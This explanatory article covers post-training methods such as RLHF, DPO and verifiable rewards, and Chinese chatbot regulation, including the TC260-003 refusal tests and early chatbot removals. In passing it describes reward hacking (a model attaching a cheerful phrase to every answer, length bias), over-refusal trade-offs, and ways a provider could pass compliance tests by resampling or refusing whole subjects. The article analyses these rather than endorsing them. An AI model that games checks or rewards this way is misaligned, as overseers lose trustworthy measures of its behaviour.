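# Post-training at Chinese AI developers, from early chatbots to open reasoning models

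## Post-training and the Chinese developers who do it

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. Much of what users notice in a chatbot, including its tone and the requests it refuses, comes from post-training.

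In China, regulation also affects post-training. A provider must submit a safety assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, before opening a chatbot to the public. The rules require such services to "uphold the core socialist values" (translation from Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). The methods that make a model polite and helpful can also make it decline political questions.

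### One prompt through the 2022 recipe

Most developers started from a recipe by OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, used a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old to show the trouble with GPT-3, a pretrained model. GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random web page. InstructGPT, the post-trained version, answered, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages of training, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

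The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate answers written by people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, some of which came from customers and some from the contractors themselves. For the Moon prompt, a contractor would write a few simple sentences, and training would raise the probability that the model produces those sentences, token by token. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. Imitation is limited because a person must write every example and the model gets no feedback on its own attempts.

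The second stage therefore collects judgements of the model's attempts. The model produces between four and nine answers to a prompt and a contractor ranks them, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. From some 33,000 prompts of this kind OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimizes

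$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between two scores counts. If the child-friendly answer scores two points above the lecture on relativity, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers it at about 88 percent. These scores are a rough instrument. Contractors agreed with one another in about 73 percent of cases, and in a cross-validation experiment reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group with an accuracy of about 70 percent.

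In the third stage the model practises. It receives one of 31,000 prompts, this time without any human label, and writes an answer, which the reward model scores. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes answers that beat expectations more likely and disappointing ones less likely. The expectation comes from a further network, the value network, which has to learn alongside the model. Researchers call the procedure as a whole reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its objective fits on one line:

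$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the SFT model it started from. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could produce answers unlike anything the contractors ranked, where the reward model's scores mean little. For example, if some cheerful opening phrase earned a high score whatever followed it, the model might learn to attach it to every answer.

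Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of these contractors had also supplied the training data, but a separate group that had supplied none had much the same preferences. The training also lowered scores on several standard language tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the third stage.

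OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this process took less than 2 percent of the computation and data used in pretraining, and says it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Needing so little computation and data helps explain how quickly other companies could attempt it. OpenAI's data was harder to copy because more than 96 percent of the examples were in English and, as Ouyang and colleagues note, the preferences in them were those of a particular group of contractors and researchers. Developers elsewhere have to decide whose judgement goes into the rankings, and in China the state has a part in that decision.

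### Preferences without a reward model

RLHF keeps several large networks running at once and is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the same objective has a shortcut. The best possible model for any reward has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, nobody can compute it in practice, which makes the formula look useless.

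The trick is to read it backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The comparison model from the second stage of RLHF uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs:

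$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Every quantity in the loss is a probability that one of two language models assigns to an answer. The ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's replaces the separate reward model. At the start of training, both ratios equal one, so the loss treats the two answers in each pair as equally likely to be preferred. Training then raises the probability of the simple Moon answer relative to the lecture, with the strongest adjustments on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

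DPO can save considerable computing time. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that PPO took roughly 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. Average scores were about the same, though the researchers note that more tuning might have improved PPO's. The drawback of DPO is that, in its basic form, it learns from a fixed collection of comparisons and never tries out new answers during training, so it depends heavily on how well that collection covers what the model will later produce.

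### Rewards that a program can check

A simple program can check the answer to "What is 17 times 24?", but nobody can write one that decides whether an explanation suits a six-year-old. When a program can check the answer, a verifiable reward can replace the reward model with that check, giving a fixed reward if the answer passes and nothing if it fails. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including its penalty, and set the reward for a correct answer at 10. They used roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with requirements that a program can check.

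The gains in this early version were small. On a test of school arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5. Adding a reward model's scores on top of the check made the results noisier. Nor did the check remove the need for the penalty, since models that moved too far from their starting point lost ground on other tests. Even so, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) now treats this stage as a forerunner of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. (Chinese developers often pair such rewards with GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek that compares several answers to the same prompt and so needs no value network.)

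Verifiable rewards work well with chains of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. They gave a Google model with 540 billion parameters eight worked examples in its prompt, with no further training. The model then wrote out its own steps and set a record on the same kind of school arithmetic. Reinforcement learning can make this behavior permanent. The model writes its steps, the program checks the final answer, and training makes the whole sequence more likely whenever the answer is right. Because the program doesn't check the steps, muddled reasoning that reaches the right number gets the same reward as clear reasoning.

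Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. In its most common form, it is SFT on answers from a stronger model instead of a contractor. The developer puts the Moon question to the stronger model, saves the reply and trains on it. The stronger model's chains of thought can be used the same way. Because the developer needs only the text, which any paying customer of a service can collect, companies have come into dispute over distillation.

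Developers combine these methods freely. The *Tülu 3* recipe uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Commercial laboratories run many more rounds, sometimes training specialist models and merging their weights.

### Open weights and hosted services

Developers release finished models to the public in two ways. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for download, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash this way in September 2026, under the permissive MIT licence (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). With a hosted service, the model stays on the company's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface for other programs).

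A hosted service can behave differently from the model it runs, because the service can add filters around the model. Ablove and colleagues examined five Chinese services in March 2025 by intercepting the traffic between browser and server. They found filters that blocked users' questions, the model's answers and web search results. In some cases, a nearly complete answer had already reached the user's machine when the service replaced it with an error message. A refusal on a Chinese website is therefore weak evidence about how the model behind it was trained.

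Which weights a company releases also affects what outsiders can learn about its post-training. On 6 November 2026 Baidu published ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a model with 280 billion parameters, according to *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). "Base" means the model has only been pretrained. Five days later Baidu offered paying developers what TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) calls the first post-trained version, and it released those weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Outsiders need both sets of weights to tell which habits came from the pretraining text, because they can then put the same question to the model before and after post-training.

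### The developers

Nine organizations recur in what follows. Three are large internet companies, five are younger firms, and one is a research institute.

| Developer | Founding background | First public chatbot | First open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Search-engine company | ERNIE Bot (August 2023) | ERNIE 4.5 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce group | Tongyi Qianwen, now Qwen (2023) | Qwen-7B |
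| ByteDance | Company behind TikTok | Doubao (August 2023) | Seed series |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Spin-off from Tsinghua University | ChatGLM | GLM-130B |
| MiniMax | Start-up of former staff of SenseTime, a computer-vision company | Glow, an app for talking with invented characters | MiniMax-Text-01 |
| Baichuan | Start-up of Wang Xiaochuan, former head of the search company Sogou | Baichuan | Baichuan-7B |
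| Moonshot AI | Start-up of 2023 | Kimi (October 2023) | Moonlight |
| DeepSeek | Offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek Coder |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | InternLM | InternLM-7B |

By late 2026 several Chinese developers were releasing models every few weeks. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September and credited "larger-scale RL post-training" and new pretraining methods for results better than its previous flagship's (DeepSeek, 2026). It released an update on 17 October, which The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* describes as minor. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi blog calls it the company's most capable open-weight model.

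Alibaba, by contrast, launched its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November with closed weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Baidu had meanwhile opened its newest model, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap". Openness among Chinese developers is a commercial choice that a company can reverse with its next release, and each reversal changes what outsiders can test.

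Outsiders learn about post-training in China from several kinds of evidence, all incomplete. Legal texts set out what companies must do, which may differ from what they do. Companies' own technical reports are the only direct accounts of how they trained their models, but the companies choose what to include. Developers everywhere are least willing to share post-training data, and Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on a popular public ranking in November 2024 had released theirs. Experiments with algorithms can isolate the effect of one change, but usually on smaller models and on problems with checkable answers. Anyone can inspect published code and datasets, though a company may have trained its product with something else. American providers' logs can provide evidence about distillation, but those providers compete with the firms the logs implicate. Audits of hosted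 services record only outputs, so they canneasily separate the effects of a model's training from those of the filters around it. Experiments on downloaded weights avoid the filters and let researchers look inside the network, but they start with the released model, after its training has finished.

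## Early chatbot shutdowns and the rules a chatbot must meet before release

Chinese companies offered chatbots to the public for years before the CAC required them to file. In 2017 and again in February 2023, chatbots went offline after giving political answers at odds with the official line, although no published evidence settles whether the answers were the reason. Under the rules that followed, chatbots are checked before launch against numerical criteria, which developers can train a model towards.

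### XiaoIce and the removals of 2017

Microsoft launched XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China in May 2014, more as a companion than an assistant, with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) put its audience at 660 million users in five countries. Microsoft's main measure of success was the average number of turns in a conversation, which rose from 5 in the first version to 23 by 2018. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the company's own study.

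XiaoIce composed few replies from scratch. The system first rewrote the user's message to fill in missing context, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then searched stored pairs of messages and replies, taken from web forums and XiaoIce's past chats, for up to 400 candidate replies. A neural network trained on those pairs generated up to 20 more, and a search of sentences from public lectures and news articles added up to 400. A ranking model scored the candidates for relevance, coherence with the conversation and fit with the persona, and the system picked one at random from those that scored above a threshold. By 2018, 70 percent of replies came from XiaoIce's own earlier conversations.

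The ranking model learned from 50,000 dialogues that people had labelled from 0 to 2. For a user with a stomach ache, "Exercise is good for your health" scored 0, a question about drinking hot water scored 1, and an invitation to talk as a distraction scored 2. The ranker resembles the reward model in RLHF, but its scores only determined which finished reply to send and were not used to retrain the network that wrote the replies.

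Microsoft therefore controlled XiaoIce's replies mainly by limiting what it could draw on. Filters removed inappropriate content from the stored pairs. If a user's message contained such content, the system could give a hand-written reply, such as a suggestion to talk about something else. But a sentence that the filters missed could turn up in any later conversation.

In 2017 Tencent offered two chatbots, BabyQ and a version of XiaoIce, on its messaging app QQ. When a user wrote "Long Live the Communist Party", BabyQ asked whether "such corrupt and incapable politics" could last, according to *Chinese chatbots deleted after criticising the ruling Communist Party* (Oppenheim, 2017). XiaoIce said its "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, was to move to the United States, Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*. Both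 chatbots were gone from QQ by early August.

The removal is well documented. Users who opened XiaoIce on QQ found a maintenance notice, and Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* quotes Tencent as saying that independent companies provided the chatbots and that it was "adjusting the services". The motive is inferred from the timing. Liu presents BabyQ's disloyal reply as its offence, but also writes that it was unclear whether Tencent acted on its own or on a government order. Turing Robot, the Beijing company that developed BabyQ with Tencent, said it did not know of the removal.

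People may well have written the offending replies. According to Zhou and colleagues, XiaoIce's neural reply generator arrived with its fifth generation. Microsoft launched that version in August 2017, the same month the press reported the removal. Until then, XiaoIce's general conversation relied on retrieving replies from a database, so the line about the United States was probably something a person had once typed, perhaps as a joke. If so, deleting it from the database would have fixed the problem. A language model's answers can't be deleted this way, because the parameters that produce them also produce everything else it writes.

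### ChatYuan, February 2023

ChatYuan was one of the first Chinese services to follow ChatGPT. The Hangzhou start-up Yuanyu Intelligent ran it inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) reports that it launched on 3 February and that a notice on 9 February said it had stopped for violating regulations. A later notice referred to system maintenance and a quick return. Feng's *Chinese tech firms take heed of country's strict online moderation* dates the launch to January and mentions only the maintenance.

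Reporters and social media users looked for the cause of the shutdown in ChatYuan's answers. One viral screenshot showed an answer that listed weak exports, a property bubble and pressure on employment, and described the outlook for China's economy as not optimistic. Georgetown Security Studies Review adds that the chatbot named Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine, and Taiwan News mentions references to Xi's dictatorship. These answers were awkward for the company, but none of the reports documents an order from the authorities, and the notice did not identify the regulation.

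ChatYuan may instead have been suspended in a general sweep of ChatGPT-like services on Tencent's platform. In the same month, two WeChat apps that merely gave users access to ChatGPT also announced their suspension for a "violation of relevant laws and regulations", again without naming any, according to Yeung and Chang, in *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up*. The violation need not have concerned content. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, already covered text generation and required services able to influence public opinion to file their algorithms, according to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (an overview of Chinese AI regulation).

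ChatYuan had a political filter. When a user asked for its view of Xi Jinping, it replied that the entry contained "rule-breaking terms". Xu Liang, the company's founder, told Feng that the system filtered certain keywords and that human moderators would start the following week. A keyword filter can catch a leader's name, but not the gloomy paragraph about the economy, which used only ordinary words. To keep such answers from users, a company needs either a second model that checks the chatbot's output or a chatbot trained not to write them.

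### From the April 2023 draft to the Interim Measures

Two months after ChatYuan's suspension, the CAC published a draft regulation for generative AI. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out in July 2023 and took effect on 15 August.

The final Measures are milder than the draft. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can promise. Article 4 of the Measures instead requires effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability. The draft also set a deadline for retraining a model that had produced prohibited content. The Measures drop the deadline but still list retraining among the remedies, which gives providers a legal reason to use post-training as well as filters. The Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology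 without offering it to the public in mainland China.

Article 4 still requires providers to uphold the core socialist values and prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, harms the image of the country or undermines national unity. It also forbids terrorism, violence, pornography and ethnic discrimination, much of which developers elsewhere also try to prevent. A provider in China therefore has to build both ordinary safety measures and political censorship into its product.

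Article 17 makes these duties a condition of release. Services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The draft had required an assessment of every service offered to the public. In practice the narrower wording exempts few chatbots, since almost any program that discusses the news with the public could influence opinion.

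Companies can release a chatbot to the public through either filing or registration. A provider with its own model applies for filing through its local cyberspace office and completes the procedure with the CAC in Beijing. Registration is a simpler process, handled by the local office, for applications that call an already filed model, for instance through an API. Either way, the application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. For example, a start-up that builds a homework helper on Alibaba's Qwen can register the helper and rely on Alibaba's filing for the model.

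### The tests in TC260-003

The Measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provided the details in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Six of the nine developers introduced above helped to draft it: Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

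The document is not law, but Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes it as a provisional text that companies follow because the regulator supports it. When released, it was the only official source of detail for the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers violations of the core socialist values, and its entries closely follow Article 4. The second covers discrimination. The other three cover commercial wrongs (such as copyright infringement), harm to individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive uses such as medical information.

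A provider must test its training data and its model against these risks:

| What the provider tests | Drawn from | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | All training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with keywords and classifiers | All training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
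| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions or more | 1,000 questions for each of three checks | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500 or more | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | A bank of 500 or more | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

People, keyword searches and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check the model's answers separately, and at least 90 percent of the answers must pass each check. The bank of questions the model should refuse covers the eight political and public-order risks and the nine kinds of discrimination, with at least 20 questions on each.

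The requirement in the last row is less expected in a censorship rule. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Many of these subjects are close to forbidden ones, so a model that refuses every question about China's political system may fail on the questions it should answer, even though it will do well on those it should refuse. Under the same document, providers are to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously solicit illegal content, and to answer all others normally.

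### Hitting a two-sided target

For the bank of questions to refuse, 95 percent of 300 questions means that the model must refuse at least 285. Because the questions are a random sample, a model's result depends partly on luck. If a model refuses a share $p$ of such questions in the long run, and the bank is much larger than the sample, its chance of passing is roughly

$$P(\text{pass})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{284.5-300p}{\sqrt{300\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

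where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 284.5 adjusts for the fact that refusals come in whole numbers. A model that truly refuses 96 percent of these questions expects 288 refusals, give or take about 3.4, and passes about 85 percent of the time. A model at 94 percent expects 282 and passes about 27 percent of the time. For a comfortable margin a developer would want about 97 percent, where failure happens only once or twice in a hundred attempts.

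Similar arithmetic applies to the questions a model should answer, of which it may refuse at most 15 in 300. A model that wrongly refuses 4 percent of them passes about 85 percent of the time, and one that wrongly refuses 6 percent passes about 27 percent of the time. If chance affects the two tests independently, a model that refuses 96 percent of the questions it should refuse and 4 percent of those it should answer passes both about 72 percent of the time. A developer who increases correct refusals by making the model generally more cautious is likely to increase wrong refusals too.

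For post-training, the developer needs examples of questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer. The contractor ranks a refusal above an answer for a question about how to organize the overthrow of the government, but an answer above a refusal for a question about how the National People's Congress works. SFT can teach the model both responses, and RLHF or DPO can use such ranked pairs to make it better at choosing between them. The more similar the wording of the two sets of questions, the more examples the model needs to distinguish them, and a keyword filter can hardly distinguish them at all.

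The refusal tests count only refusals, so a model could answer a question about a contested episode in Chinese history by leaving out the contested part and still pass the must-answer test. In the separate test of the model's answers, an answer fails if it "harms the image of the state". Together the tests reward steered answers, which do not refuse but replace the facts with an official narrative or frame them with one. TC260 also directs providers to guide the model towards "positive" content.

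TC260-003 covers the model as well as the service around it. It defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. Read literally, this means that a filter that replaces bad answers with error messages cannot help a model pass the test of its answers. Providers must also treat safety as one of the main measures of quality during training, and fix problems found after launch with "targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning". They must write separate annotation rules for usefulness and safety, and at least one reviewer must approve each safety annotation.

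Filters are still necessary. A company can add the name of a new scandal to a keyword list within minutes, while retraining and retesting a model takes much longer. The document recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly, and a bank of questions to refuse, updated monthly. The service must also check what users type and take measures such as suspension against anyone who enters illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day.

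The provider builds the question banks and may run the tests itself, so it largely controls how hard the questions are. The section on refusals also does not limit how often it may draw a sample. In three independent draws, the model at 94 percent would pass at least once about 61 percent of the time. Because the banks can be small, a model could also refuse every question on one subject and usually still pass. If the bank of questions to answer contains 500 questions, as few as 20 may concern a given subject, such as history. A model that refused all 20 and nothing else would face about 12 of them in a sample of 300, and would stay within the limit of 15 refusals about 95 percent of the time.

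Missing a pass mark does not automatically block a service. The assessment report can conclude that the requirements are "partially met", with reasons and a plan for improvement, and a provider may propose other measures if it can prove that they achieve the same effect. The provider prepares the report in-house, and three responsible people sign it, including the company's legal representative. The regulator can use the report as a reference for its own judgement and can be stricter. The pass marks are therefore good evidence of what developers aim for but weaker evidence of how their released models behave.

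### The national standard of 2025

China has since turned the technical document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, according to SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. Its introduction still links it directly to the pre-release requirements in Article 17, because the standard is meant to support filing, registration, testing and evaluation for services that can shape public opinion.

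In TC260-003, the list of risks was normative, meaning it was part of the requirements. The Chinese text of SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) labels both the list of risks and the assessment methods as informative appendices, meaning they offer guidance. On paper, this gives providers more freedom in how they demonstrate safety, but the officials who review filings may not allow it.

Two companion standards address post-training more directly. GB/T 45674 covers the safety of data annotation, in which people write and rank answers, and GB/T 45652 covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the second. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring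 content that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. Such a rule applies to a model's training examples, before anyone tests its answers.

In the introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the main standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the more stringent measures, because competition in the Chinese industry is fierce and new models appear rapidly. It singles out the standard's added detail on personal information and copyrighted works in training data. Political content is easier to police, because an official can check it by typing a question, as can any user, who can also take a screenshot.

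### Filings and enforcement

The filing lists have grown quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The first ten months of 2026 brought 497 new filings, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

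Registrations are growing faster than filings, with 224 registrations added in September and October 2026 compared with 133 filings. Each registered application inherits the training of the model it calls, so the training choices of a limited number of model developers affect many products. The CAC's figures cover only successful cases and don't include the number of failed applicants, how often providers had to retrain a model before approval, or the scores the models reached.

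Enforcement against services already online is harder to track. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI, and its targets included services that had skipped the filing procedure. Such campaigns mostly punish small operators for missing paperwork, and they show little about how strictly officials judge the answers of a large company's filed model.

The newest rules, which took effect in July 2026, cover human-like interaction services, the kind of product XiaoIce was. 解 and colleagues treat them as completing a regulatory system that began with recommendation algorithms in 2022. The filings for September and October include one human-like interaction service. XiaoIce's makers optimized for long conversations but saw part of the problem with doing so. They wrote that they worried users might become addicted, and they limited each session to 30 minutes after one exchange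 had run past 29 hours. Developers who train companion chatbots on user engagement today face the same conflict, and their models are much more fluent.

### Published weights and other open questions

The texts regulate services, and a file of model weights may not count as one. TC260 defines a provider as an organization or individual that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A website and an API clearly qualify. A download page is not listed, but a regulator could include it under "etc." TC260-003 contains no separate test for a model that a company only releases for download.

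The rules still affect open-weight models indirectly. A provider that builds a public service on another company's foundation model must choose one that has completed filing, so developers that want Chinese businesses to adopt their weights have a commercial reason to file. Geopolitechs observed in 2024 that strictly enforcing this requirement would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then building on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, although use for research and development remained exempt.

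Where a model runs does not seem to matter much to whether a service must be filed. Notices from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for July to October 2026 list ten newly filed services that run on the user's phone. Seven were filed in the first two months, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the CAC lists three for the next two. In these cases a company still offers the service. If a private person downloads a model and runs it at home, nobody is offering a service to the public, and the filing rules do not obviously apply.

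TC260-003 does not require the weights a company publishes to match those it submitted for assessment, or the model it offers abroad to match the one it offers in China. A developer could therefore train one version for the Chinese service and release another. But separate versions cost money to train and maintain, and if a company publishes its only post-trained model, users abroad also get whatever behavior the company trained into it to pass the Chinese tests.

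TC260-003 requires providers to set up a procedure for reassessing safety in-house after "important" updates, but it does not define "important". For a company that releases a new model every few weeks, how often the tests apply depends on that definition. The document also predates the spread of reasoning models in China. It defines model-generated content as everything the model outputs before further processing, which on its face would include a reasoning model's long chain of thought. Such a model could give an acceptable final answer and still fail because of the reasoning that led to it.

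## Baidu and Zhipu: from the first chatbots of 2023 to open weights

Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, and Zhipu's ChatGLM service opened in the same first batch. Both companies had started from OpenAI's recipe. Zhipu and its partners at Tsinghua University published weights and papers from the start, while Baidu mostly issued product announcements until 2025, so most of what outsiders know about the early methods comes from Zhipu.

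### Two launches in one week

Baidu presented ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023 with recorded demonstrations, and at first admitted users by invitation. The company named six ingredients, describing three (SFT, RLHF and prompts) as common to all models of this kind and claiming the other three as its own strengths. "Knowledge enhancement" drew on Baidu's database of facts about people, places and things. "Retrieval enhancement", which is not a training method, gave the model search results to read before it answered. "Dialogue enhancement" helped it keep track of a conversation. The list shows that Baidu used RLHF, but not how many comparisons it collected or what it told annotators to prefer.

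Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B in the same week. It described the training about as briefly as Baidu had, but it published the model's weights. With 6 billion parameters, the bilingual model was small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card when compressed. A full account of Zhipu's methods followed a year later.

### How Zhipu collected preferences

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training used for Zhipu's website and apps. The training follows OpenAI's order of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning, and uses the same loss for the reward model. The team made additions in response to problems it encountered.

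The first problem was finding prompts whose answers were worth comparing. A classifier checked whether each prompt had a clear intention, made sense and could be answered. A request to plan a three-day trip to Beijing for under 5,000 passed. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" failed because it did not make sense, and a question about tomorrow's winning lottery number failed because no model could answer it.

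An annotator then saw a prompt with two answers and chose the better one, following guidelines on helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness included fluency, so mixing Chinese and English counted against an answer. Safety meant avoiding harmful or toxic content, as well as content that "could potentially provoke controversy", a phrase broad enough to include politics. Because the annotator judged helpfulness and safety in one choice, the reward model learned a single score, and a low score could mean that an answer was unhelpful or unsafe.

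The team removed ties and cycles (cases where annotators preferred answer A to B, B to C and C to A). This left 221,866 comparisons, from conversations that averaged 2.4 turns.

### Correcting the reward model

People tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, and a reward model can learn to score length instead of content. Hou and colleagues countered this with "bucket-based length balancing". They sorted pairs of answers into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one.

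Suppose a bucket holds 1,000 pairs whose answers differ by 100 to 150 tokens, and the longer answer won 700 of them. Dropping 400 of those 700 leaves 300 wins on each side, so length no longer predicts the winner in that bucket. Balancing the whole dataset at once would not be enough, because longer answers could still win most pairs with a large length difference and lose most pairs with a small one. The method may also discard some pairs in which the longer answer was better.

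A second correction concerned the scores themselves. The standard loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so a model that gives a pair 101 and 99 does as well as one that gives 1 and −1. The team saw the scores swing widely during training and added a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REG}}=r(x,y_w)^2+r(x,y_l)^2.$$

For a gap of two points, this penalty is smallest when the scores are 1 and −1, so it pulls the scores towards zero.

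The finished reward model predicted human preferences only roughly. On a test set of carefully checked human choices, the 32-billion-parameter version agreed with people 65 percent of the time and the 6-billion version 59 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. OpenAI's reward models had agreed about 70 percent of the time with people whose choices were not used in training, though on different data. Hou and colleagues took the small gain from a model five times larger as a sign that scale alone would not help much.

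### Keeping reinforcement learning stable

Zhipu used PPO, which took two to three days for the larger model on at least eight servers, each with eight high-end graphics processors. Generating the answers took more than 80 percent of that time. To avoid wasting it, the team first had the model write several answers to every prompt, then dropped prompts whose answers all got about the same score from the reward model, because the model learns little from such prompts.

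Scores also varied a great deal between tasks. If answers to requests for a poem usually score about 4 and answers to sums about 0, an ordinary poem at 4 looks better than an excellent solution at 1. Hou and colleagues therefore had the model write one reference answer to each prompt before training, and rewarded only the improvement on it:

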